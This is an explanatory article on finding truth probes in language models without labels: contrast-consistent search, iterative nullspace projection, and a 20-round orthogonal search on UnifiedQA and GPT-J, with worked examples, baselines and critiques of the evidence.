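# Repeated Orthogonal Searches for Truth Probes in Language Models

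## What is a truth-like probe, and how is one found without labels?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have labeled true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. Repeated orthogonal search runs a method of this kind many times on the same model, each time excluding the information that earlier probes used, and it keeps finding accurate probes. Researchers first proposed finding truth probes without labels as a way to learn a model's conclusions about questions that people cannot check, so it matters how many such probes there are and whether anyone can pick the right one.

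### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, computes 4,096 of them at each layer and position. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how researchers have used linear probes to recover syntax, facts and sentiment from many kinds of model. The success of such simple classifiers is the main support for the idea that models store many features in a roughly linear way.

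Suppose a model has only two activations, so that each statement can be plotted as a dot on a graph. The dots for true statements lie mostly high on the graph, and the dots for false ones mostly low. A horizontal line between the two groups is the probe's decision boundary. The probe's direction is an arrow pointing straight up, at right angles to that line. It is given by the probe's list of weights, scaled to length one. Applying the probe means measuring how far each dot lies along the arrow.

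Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. On the sheet, the arrow pointing right is orthogonal to the arrow pointing up, so moving a dot to the right doesn't change its height. A space can have as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, which is two for a flat sheet and 4,096 for a space of 4,096 activations.

The direction that best separates true statements from false ones can differ from the direction in which a statement moves when its truth value flips. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) illustrates this with a picture similar to the one above. If another property of the statements is stored in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, both clouds of dots tilt. The boundary between them tilts too, so the direction perpendicular to it no longer matches the direction from a false statement to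 its true counterpart.

A model also doesn't have a single truth direction that works in every setting. Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from this result. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the directions also vary by layer, differ between factual and reasoning tasks, and change with the instructions in the prompt.

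### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which uses contrast pairs. A contrast pair is a question completed in two opposite ways, exactly one of which is true. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". The experimenter runs both halves through the model and records the activations at the last token of each. CCS is not given labels for which half is true.

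The two halves of a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth, and the last word may well be the more prominent difference in the model's activations. CCS therefore averages the activations of all the "Yes" halves and subtracts that average from each half's activations, then does the same for the "No" halves.

Suppose that in the two-number model, left–right position mostly reflects the last word and height mostly reflects truth. The "Yes" half of the cat pair sits at (4.5, 3.2) and the "No" half at (−3.5, −0.4). Over the whole dataset, the "Yes" halves average (4, 1) and the "No" halves (−4, 1). Subtracting each average from the matching half moves the pair to (0.5, 2.2) and (0.5, −1.4). This removes the wide gap caused by the word but keeps the gap in height.

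That gap survives because the right answer is "Yes" for about half of the questions, so the average of the "Yes" halves doesn't lean towards true or false. If every right answer were "Yes", subtracting the average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on unbalanced sets of solutions to school mathematics problems. As expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were wrong, it did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

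The probe now turns each half into a number between 0 and 1. It takes the weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and passes the result through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which sends large positive sums towards 1, large negative sums towards 0, and zero to 0.5. Call the outputs for the two halves p⁺ and p⁻. CCS looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

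(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term, the consistency term, is zero when the two outputs sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², penalises that because it is small only when one of the two outputs is close to zero.

For the cat pair, a probe that reads only height has sums of 2.2 and −1.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.90 and 0.20. The consistency term is (1.10 − 1)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.20² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The table compares this probe with some others on the same pair.

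| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads height | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reads height, all weights reversed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reads left–right position, averages subtracted | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reads left–right position, averages not subtracted | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
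| Always outputs 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Without the subtraction, the search would select a probe that detects the word "Yes". This probe has almost zero loss, but it would label "Yes" as the correct answer to every question in the dataset.

To find the weights, Burns and colleagues started from random values and adjusted them step by step to lower the loss. They did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which are two estimates of the same probability, and compared the result with 0.5. For the cat pair, the average of 0.90 and 0.80 is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" half has the larger weighted sum. Only the difference between the two halves matters,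 so true and false statements need not fall on opposite sides of any one boundary.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets of questions and classification tasks. One model had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In UnifiedQA, one of the models, adding a prefix full of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like evidence that the model had knowledge it did not express, though the researchers noted that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the model's outputs.

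The loss seems to contribute less to the method's success than its motivation suggests. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the halves of each pair and found the direction along which those differences vary most, the top principal component. That method has no consistency term, and it scored 70.1%. Fry and colleagues tried several other loss functions, got similar or better accuracy, and concluded that the method works because of the contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem removed one term at a time on five datasets where CCS works well. The confidence term alone still gave between 81% and 100%, while the consistency term alone gave between 60% and 70%. Their explanation is that the confidence term steers the search towards directions along which the activations vary a great deal, and in well-made contrast pairs truth is often one of those directions. The method is unreliable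 when the pairs are less clean. In Llama-2-7b, average accuracy ranged from 100% down to about chance across nine datasets.

### The undecided sign

Flipping the sign of every weight in a probe reverses its answer to every question. The loss can't be used to choose between the two versions. In the table above, the reversed probe gives the wrong answer on whether cats are mammals, but its loss is slightly lower than the correct probe's.

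The small difference between 0.05 and 0.02 carries no information about truth. It arises because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The same asymmetry gives a constant output of 0.4 a lower loss than a constant 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed this asymmetry by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that a probe and its reverse have exactly the same loss.

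Burns and colleagues chose between the two versions by scoring both against the correct answers of the test set and reporting the better score. Most later work chooses the sign the same way, as Canavan and colleagues did in 2026. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels, so the reported accuracy is not wholly unsupervised. It also means that no probe can score below 50%, since one that is right on 35% of the questions is reported as 65% accurate. A fairer baseline than 50% is therefore an untrained probe with random weights, scored in the same way, which averaged about 64% in the experiments of Fry and colleagues.

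In principle, logic can determine the sign instead. If the probe gives two statements opposite verdicts, one must be true and the other false, whichever verdict means "true". Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and the probe's verdict on that compound statement is the one that means "false". Burns and colleagues described this method in an appendix but did not use it in their evaluations. It works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements.

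### Two senses of "truth-like"

Researchers call a probe truth-like in two senses. The first is that it has a low consistency loss, meaning that across many contrast pairs its outputs are confident and sum to nearly one. Measuring this loss requires no labels. The second is that the probe is highly accurate on questions whose answers people already know. The case for unsupervised search depends on low loss being a good guide to accuracy, but a probe can have low loss and low accuracy, or high loss and high accuracy.

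Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can have zero loss and no connection with truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" half of a pair and 0 for the "No" half when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two outputs always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero on every pair. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute such a property from the activations, or that training would find such a probe.

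The same group showed in an experiment that this does happen. They built contrast pairs from film reviews, with one half ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", after both halves of each pair. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, the probe's answers matched the inserted word every time.

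Features less artificial than the bananas and sheds can have the same effect. Canavan and colleagues used political claims from a fact-checking website and worded the prompt to ask whether each claim was correct. The labels from CCS still matched the political leaning of the claims better than their accuracy. No one could have detected this mistake from the output without the correct answers to compare against.

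Fry and colleagues found the opposite case, a probe with high accuracy but a poor loss. It was right 98% of the time on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but its outputs bunched around 0.5, which puts its loss near 0.25, higher than the loss from always outputting 0.4. Another probe, trained on a different part of the same model, gave far more confident outputs and was right 52% of the time. Fry and colleagues advise against reading the outputs as probabilities at all.

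### Why the number of probes matters

Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, expected a capable model to contain more than one truth-like feature. One would represent what the model itself takes to be true, and another might represent what a human would say. Both would satisfy the same consistency conditions. He thought there would be only a few such features, so a search could list them all and a little extra information would identify the right one.

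An unsupervised search is useful only if its user can pick out the right probe from those it returns, so the plan depends on how many there are. People search without labels to get answers to questions that nobody can answer, and nobody can score the candidate probes on those questions either. If the search returns one probe, the user only has to determine its sign, which is which end of its scale means true. If it returns two, the user must also choose between them, and each further candidate that disagrees with the rest increases the information the user needs beyond what the loss provides.

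## How does a search that removes its earlier findings work?

One run of CCS returns one probe and doesn't show how many others would have done as well. To look for another, a researcher can remove the direction the first probe used from the activations and search again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this loop in *Null It Out* as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They used classifiers trained on labeled data to erase gender from word embeddings. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes Recursive CCS, which replaces the labeled classifier with CCS. The idea came from Nora Belrose.

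### The loop

1. Search for a linear probe and scale its weights to length one. Call the result w₁.
2. Replace every activation vector x by x − (w₁·x)w₁.
3. Search again on the changed vectors. Call the new direction w₂ and remove it in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or for a fixed number of rounds.

The probe's weighted sum, w₁·x, measures how far x lies along the direction w₁. Multiplying w₁ by that number gives the part of x along w₁, which step 2 subtracts. Every vector then has a weighted sum of zero on the old probe, so the probe gives every statement the same score. If the vectors are drawn as dots on a flat sheet with w₁ pointing straight up, the step sets every dot's height to zero and leaves its left–right position unchanged.

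This example uses a model with three activations and eight statements, four true and four false. Each false statement has the activations of a true one with every sign reversed, so the true statement at (7, 1, 2) has a false counterpart at (−7, −1, −2). The search uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two groups. The table shows only the true statements, since the values for the false ones differ only in sign.

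| True statement | Sum on w₁ | After round 1 | Sum on w₂ | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1, 2) | 5 | (4, −3, 2) | 5 | (0, 0, 2) |
| (7, 1, −2) | 5 | (4, −3, −2) | 5 | (0, 0, −2) |
| (7, 1, 1) | 5 | (4, −3, 1) | 5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| (−1, 7, −1) | 5 | (−4, 3, −1) | −5 | (0, 0, −1) |

In round 1, the widest gap between true and false statements is along w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every true statement has a weighted sum of 5 and every false one has −5, so the probe classifies them all correctly. Removing this direction subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) from each true statement's vector and adds it to each false one's.

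In round 2 no direction separates the two groups completely. An SVM allows some errors but penalizes them, and here it returns w₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0). This probe misclassifies two of the eight statements, the last true one and its mirror image, so its accuracy is 75%.

By round 3 only the third activation still varies. The true statements have the values 2, −2, 1 and −1 there, and the false ones have the same four values in a different order. No threshold classifies more than half of the statements correctly, so the loop stops after finding two directions that carry information about truth.

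### Projecting the data or constraining the probe

INLP changes the data. Recursive CCS, as *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* defines it, leaves the data alone and requires each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For a linear probe the two procedures amount to the same thing. Let v be the weights of any probe that reads the projected data. Its weighted sum is

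v·(x − (w₁·x)w₁) = v·x − (w₁·x)(v·w₁) = (v − (v·w₁)w₁)·x

The last expression is the weighted sum of a different probe on the original data, whose weights are v with the part along w₁ removed. Every probe on the projected data therefore has a corresponding probe on the original data that is orthogonal to w₁ and gives the same outputs. In the worked example, w₂ gives the original vector (7, 1, 2) a sum of 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, the same as after the projection.

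The weights v may still have a component along w₁. This doesn't affect the outputs, because the projected data have no component in that direction, but the trained directions may not be exactly orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that v has no such component if training starts with all weights at zero and uses gradient descent on a convex loss. Each training step then adds a multiple of a projected training vector to the weights. These vectors are all orthogonal to w₁, so the weights stay orthogonal to it too. CCS starts from random weights, which usually have some component along w₁. Requiring v to be orthogonal to w₁ avoids the problem.

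Orthogonality also ensures that later removals don't undo earlier ones. Suppose round 1 removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves a statement at (0, 1). If round 2 removes (0.6, 0.8), which is not orthogonal to (1, 0), the statement moves to (−0.48, 0.36), and its first activation is no longer zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that this can't happen with orthogonal directions. In matrix form, removing a direction w means multiplying by P = I − wwᵀ, where I leaves a vector unchanged and wwᵀ extracts its part along w. Two such matrices multiply to

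P₁P₂ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + w₁(w₁·w₂)w₂ᵀ

and the last term vanishes when w₁·w₂ = 0. What remains is the same in either order, changes nothing if applied a second time, and leaves only vectors orthogonal to both directions. The same reasoning extends to any number of rounds. They also bounded the side effects. Removing w changes the distance between two points by no more than the difference between their positions along w, so two words equally far along a gender direction stay exactly as far apart as before.

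Multiplying dozens of such matrices lets rounding errors build up. The INLP code therefore stores wwᵀ for each round, adds these matrices together, and recomputes a single projection onto the vectors that the sum maps to zero. The sum maps a vector to zero only if the vector is orthogonal to every stored direction. This method works even when the stored directions are not quite orthogonal to each other.

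### Erasing gender from word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to stop classifiers from relying on properties such as gender or race. Earlier methods removed a direction picked by hand, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", but words still clustered by gender afterwards. Their method, INLP, instead learns the directions from labeled examples. It aims for linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict the label better than by always guessing the most common class.

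The main test used GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers. From the 150,000 most common words, the researchers took the 7,500 furthest towards the male end of the he–she direction, the 7,500 furthest towards the female end, and 7,500 neutral ones. They set aside 30% of these words for testing and ran INLP for 35 rounds with an SVM. Ravfogel and Elazar's blog post about the work, *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, adds figures for the first removals.

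| What was removed | Accuracy of a linear gender classifier afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| 3 hand-picked directions | 98.7% |
| 10 hand-picked directions | 80.7% |
| The first learned direction | 86% |
| Directions from 10 rounds of INLP | 54.4% |
| Directions from 35 rounds of INLP | 49.3% |

One learned direction removed more gender information than three hand-picked ones, and ten rounds of learning brought accuracy at predicting gender close to chance. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. In *nullspace projection*, the notes to their published code, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) warn users not to treat the resulting vectors as gender-neutral.

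A second experiment removed gender from three representations of 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The researchers trained 300 SVMs for the representation from BERT, a 2018 language model, 150 SVMs for one built from word vectors, and 100 logistic regression classifiers, which are also linear, for one built from word counts. Some early directions were easy to interpret. In the word-vector version, the first seemed to capture pronouns and the third seemed to capture first names. Others were harder to explain, such as one that linked male biographies to the words "manufacturer" and "specifications".

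Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from these results that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender information. But the number of rounds is only a rough guide to the number of directions. In the word experiment, each classifier distinguished three classes and had a set of weights for each, so one round could remove more than one direction. In the biography experiment, each classifier learned from a single profession, chosen at random. A direction that separates male from female nurses may be of little use for separating biographies in general, so the 300 classifiers are weak evidence for 300 general gender directions.

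### What changes without labels

INLP uses the same labels in every round, so all 35 rounds of the word experiment concern the same property. The labels came from the he–she direction, and INLP probably removed something close to that direction in an early round. Every later classifier then learned to reproduce the same division of words from whatever correlated with it in the remaining dimensions.

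An unsupervised loop can find a different feature each round, because it returns whatever best fits the search criterion in the space that remains. *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization* (Cui, Fern and Dy, 2007) uses such a loop to group the same data in several ways. The loop sorts unlabeled data into clusters, removes the directions that distinguish the clusters, and sorts the data again. In a test where the data formed four clumps and the method was asked for two groups, the first round paired the clumps one way and the second paired them the other way. With photographs of 20 people, the first round mostly grouped the pictures by person, and the second grouped them by the way the person was facing.

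On real data, the groupings were sometimes only approximate. With 1,041 web pages from four universities, the first round grouped pages roughly by type, such as course or student pages, and the second grouped them roughly by university. In the second round, 132 of the 179 pages in one cluster came from Wisconsin, but another cluster held nearly equal numbers from all four universities.

Cui and colleagues wanted a variety of groupings, but that variety is a problem when searching for truth, because the second probe may track something else. CCS is more constrained than general clustering because it starts from contrast pairs, but it can still pick up other features, even when nothing has been removed. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice to the prompts, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About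 half of the probes trained on these prompts learned Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

High accuracy therefore means different things in the later rounds of the two methods. INLP uses labels for the target property in every round, so high accuracy in a late round shows only that some information about that property remained. Recursive CCS uses no labels to guide its later rounds, so if their results still match the truth, then truth, or something closely correlated with it, must still be easy for the search to find.

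Measuring that accuracy requires labels, so a search that stops when accuracy reaches chance needs them too. A search without labels could stop when the loss is no lower than 0.20, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. But Fry and colleagues found a probe with 98% accuracy that this rule would have rejected. Recursive CCS uses neither rule and runs for a fixed 20 rounds.

### Why only held-out accuracy counts

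A probe can fit its training statements perfectly without having found anything. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often this is possible. Take N points in d dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and label each one true or false. There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. The number of labelings that a linear probe with its threshold at zero can reproduce without error is

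C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labeling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Requiring the boundary to pass through the point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labelings produce two. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this equation repeatedly gives the formula.

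With no more points than dimensions, a probe can reproduce every labeling. With twice as many points as dimensions, it can reproduce exactly half of them. For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings.

If a researcher labels 1,000 statements by tossing a coin, some linear probe on GPT-J's 4,096 activations will almost certainly match all 1,000 labels, but it will be right only about half the time on new statements. Removing a few directions barely changes this. Cover showed that requiring a probe's weights to be orthogonal to k fixed vectors reduces the number of possible labelings it can match by as much as removing k dimensions would. After 20 rounds on other data, each removing one direction, a probe could still match any labels on up to 4,076 statements.

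Using the same statements in every round can limit later probes slightly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) note in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that if an SVM separates its training points perfectly, removing its direction makes it impossible to separate those points perfectly afterwards. This guarantees only that a later probe will make at least one error on those points, and a probe with one error in 1,000 would still look like a success. The INLP word experiment was fairly safe from this problem because it had about 11,000 training words and only 300 dimensions.

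Using the same examples to run INLP and to test the result can also push accuracy far below chance. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, ran INLP on whole datasets of product reviews labeled positive or negative. He then tested the transformed data by cross-validation, in which a classifier trains on most of the examples and predicts the rest. For reviews represented by word counts, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. After the projection, each review tended to lie closest to reviews with the opposite label.

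Johansson proved why this happens in a simple case. Suppose the projection makes the average of the positive examples coincide with the average of the negative ones. Leaving out one positive example moves the positive average away from it, so the example lies closer to the negative average, and a classifier that compares distances to the two averages mislabels it. The positions of the points therefore still contain information about the labels. In some tests Johansson could reconstruct the labels completely, even when the original data were random numbers unrelated to them. The effect was strongest when dimensions far outnumbered examples. He notes that the effect causes no trouble if the researcher learns the projections from a separate set of examples. For a repeated search, this means setting the test statements aside before the first round and using them only to score the probes.

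### How the stopping rule changes the count

Even with held-out data, the number of directions a loop finds depends on when it stops. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an INLP loop that ends once the classifiers consistently do no better than guessing the most common class. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used an accuracy threshold of 10% when removing properties such as the intermediate entity in a reasoning problem, and its loop needed no more than three rounds. One round can remove many directions when the classifier has many possible answers, so the model may have stored the property in more than three directions.

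Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiment and measured accuracy after every round. With only male and female words, accuracy fell to 50.51% after 14 rounds. With neutral words included, it fell to 34.9% after 12 rounds, close to the 33% or so expected from guessing. If the search had stopped when accuracy reached roughly chance, it would have run for 12 or 14 rounds instead of 35.

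Over the full 35 rounds of INLP, the agreement between GloVe and human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489, mostly between rounds 8 and 14. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that removing gender might explain the improvement. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by keeping the first 8 rounds and removing random directions in the other 27. Agreement averaged 0.486 over 500 runs, almost the same as with all 35 rounds of INLP. They concluded that the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions, and found no evidence that the extra rounds removed more gender information. A single projection along a better-chosen direction also brought the linear classifier close to chance.

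Untrained truth probes averaged 64% accuracy, so chance for these probes is closer to 64% than to 50%. A loop that runs until accuracy falls to 50% would therefore keep counting probes that are no better than random ones.

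## What did twenty rounds of unsupervised search find?

In March 2023, Fabien Roger's forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reported the results of running Recursive CCS for 20 rounds on two language models. Average accuracy fell only slightly, although each probe had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Roger took this as evidence that a model contains many truth-like features, rather than the few Burns had expected.

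### The models and the data

UnifiedQA is an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions. Its encoder reads the input and its decoder writes the answer. Roger used the activations from the encoder's last layer, which has 1,024 dimensions. The other model, GPT-J, was trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and Roger considered it closer to the models he cared about. He again used the last layer, which has 4,096 dimensions. Twenty rounds use up about 2% of the dimensions in UnifiedQA and 0.5% in GPT-J, so most dimensions were still left to search.

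The datasets came from the original CCS experiments and include IMDB, a set of film reviews, and COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. If a labeled probe does badly, the activations may not contain the answer in a form a linear probe can use, so we would learn little about CCS if it failed on that dataset too.

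This choice also makes the results look better than they would across all ten datasets. When Burns and colleagues used all ten, CCS averaged 82.1% accuracy on UnifiedQA and 61.7% on GPT-J. Their labeled probes averaged only 78.1% on GPT-J, so the 90% rule probably excluded several datasets for that model.

Roger trained some probes on one dataset at a time and others on all of a model's remaining datasets together. He scored every probe on each dataset separately and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. A single probe for all the datasets was about as accurate as a separate probe for each. Burns and colleagues had found the same. In their experiments, joint training raised average accuracy to 84.8% on UnifiedQA and 62.1% on GPT-J.

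The joint probes are more informative for a repeated search, because a probe that works on both film reviews and questions about causes can't be relying on a quirk of one dataset. If a joint probe is still accurate in round 20, its direction must encode something the datasets share.

### Accuracy over the rounds

In UnifiedQA, the first joint probe was right 92% of the time. The next probe, which could not use the first probe's direction, was still right 91% of the time. But in the gender experiment with word vectors, removing the first learned direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 86%.

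Roger gives only those two accuracies from the series as numbers and plots the rest. He describes the decline over all 20 rounds as slight for joint probes, especially in UnifiedQA. He concludes that at least 20 orthogonal directions are good candidates for what the model believes. By his count, choosing among them and their combinations would require at least 20 bits, though Burns replied that directions producing the same classifications would be equivalent for Burns's purposes.

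The result is weaker for individual datasets. Roger writes that the later probes had accuracies similar to the first one's on "most datasets", so there were exceptions, which an average can hide. For example, if accuracy on one of eight datasets fell from 92% to 50% and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only about five points.

The evidence is also weaker for GPT-J. IMDB is the only dataset Roger names where a GPT-J CCS probe trained on that dataset alone was highly accurate. Labeled probes had reached 90% on all the datasets he kept, so the information was present in the others, but CCS didn't find it well. If the first probe is mediocre, later probes that are equally mediocre aren't evidence of many truth directions.

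Part of the problem with GPT-J may be the choice of layer. In a separate experiment, Roger added text after the answer in each contrast pair. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer. Labeled probes were unaffected, and so was CCS on UnifiedQA. With added words like these, CCS on GPT-J did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, and the added words change what that token is likely to be. His main experiments used the last layer, so the GPT-J curve may be a poor guide to the middle of the model, where CCS could find truth more reliably.

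When accuracy was high, CCS runs with different seeds found roughly the same direction, so 20 independent runs would not have returned these 20 directions. The choice of direction to remove also matters a lot, since projecting out the mean difference between true and false statements reduced accuracy to about 50% in one step.

### How well do untrained probes do?

High accuracy in a late round is impressive only if most other directions would have done worse. Burns and colleagues hadn't tested this, so Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes at their random starting weights. For each probe, he used whichever sign gave higher accuracy, as he did for trained probes. These untrained probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Both CCS and labeled probes were still more accurate than random weights would be expected to be by chance.

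The choice of sign guarantees at least 50%, but it can't explain 75% on a large test set. A random probe does well when truth accounts for much of the difference between the halves of a pair. Suppose a model has only two activations, and the true half of each pair lies 4 units above the false half. The true half also lies 1 unit to the right in half of the pairs and 1 unit to the left in the others. A random probe sorts every pair correctly unless its direction is within about 14 degrees of horizontal. About 84% of random probes therefore score 100%, and the rest score 50%, for an average of 92%. In a real model, hundreds of other dimensions add variation, so truth has to make a much larger difference to show up along a random direction.

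Burns made a similar point in a comment on the post, calling the high scores further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent. He agreed that later work should use untrained probes as a baseline, but disputed Roger's description of CCS as better "not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that untrained probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

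Later measurements by Fry and colleagues support that doubt. The table shows their results for the encoder of a smaller version of UnifiedQA.

| Dataset | Untrained probes | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 79% | 92% | 93% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| BoolQ (reading questions) | 60% | 52% | 89% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 54% | 52% | 71% |
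| AG News (topics of news stories) | 52% | 53% | 95% |

Untrained probes did well on the two sets of reviews but scored close to chance on RTE and AG News. CCS clearly beat them only on the reviews. On AG News, CCS was barely better than chance, even though a probe trained with labels reached 95%, so the dataset would pass Roger's 90% rule in this model. In GPT-Neo, a model of the same general type as GPT-J, untrained probes averaged 56% over the five datasets and CCS 55%.

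The second joint probe in UnifiedQA reaches 91% accuracy, well above the 75% baseline for untrained probes, and a curve that falls only slightly from there should stay above that baseline. But Roger scored the untrained probes on the full activations. He reports no baseline for the space that remains after 19 directions are removed, where the twentieth probe is trained. It is probably no higher there, because the removed directions carried information about truth that a random probe loses too. Measuring it would show how much of the twentieth probe's accuracy comes from training and how much comes from almost any direction in the space being somewhat accurate.

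Another useful comparison would remove random directions instead of the ones CCS found, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did in the gender experiment. Removing 20 random directions out of 1,024 should hardly affect a later search. If removing the CCS directions lowers accuracy no more than removing random ones, the early probes used little information that the later ones lacked.

### Accurate probes with a poor loss

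Roger describes the orthogonal probes as having both high accuracy and low loss, but he measured only accuracy in each round. His separate measurements of the loss were less favorable to CCS.

He compared CCS with a probe that ignores its input and gives the same output p for both halves of every pair. The loss of such a probe is

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

This is smallest where the slope, 10p − 4, equals zero, so the best constant guess is p = 0.4, with a loss of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. (The post's footnote misprints 2p as 2p² inside the brackets, which would give a loss of 0.62 at p = 0.4.) Under the symmetric loss that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, a constant guess of 0.6 also gives the minimum loss of 0.20.

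A probe with no information about the statements can achieve a CCS loss of 0.20. On test questions, the CCS probes sometimes did worse because they were overconfident. They often gave both statements in a pair outputs close to 1 (true), or both outputs close to 0 (false).

Such a probe can still be accurate, because its answer depends only on which half gets the higher output. The table shows three ways to get the answer "Yes".

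| Verdict on the two halves | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" true, "No" false | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Both true | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.545 |
| Both false | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.545 |

If "Yes" is correct, all three rows count as right answers. But if one pair in eight looks like the middle row, the average loss reaches 0.20 even when the other seven have no loss.

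The original CCS paper, by Burns and colleagues, made the method look better because its histogram of UnifiedQA's answers on COPA used the questions on which the probe was trained. Roger redrew the histogram for test questions and found an extra bump around 0.5, where the averages of inconsistent pairs fall. Burns confirmed that the original showed training questions, and the paper now states this.

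COPA has only 500 questions, and Burns and colleagues trained on 60% of them. With one wording per question, those 300 questions give 600 activation vectors, fewer than UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions. By Cover's argument, a linear probe can then match almost any set of verdicts, and its training loss will be close to zero if its weights are large enough. Burns and colleagues used several wordings of each question, which adds vectors but no new questions.

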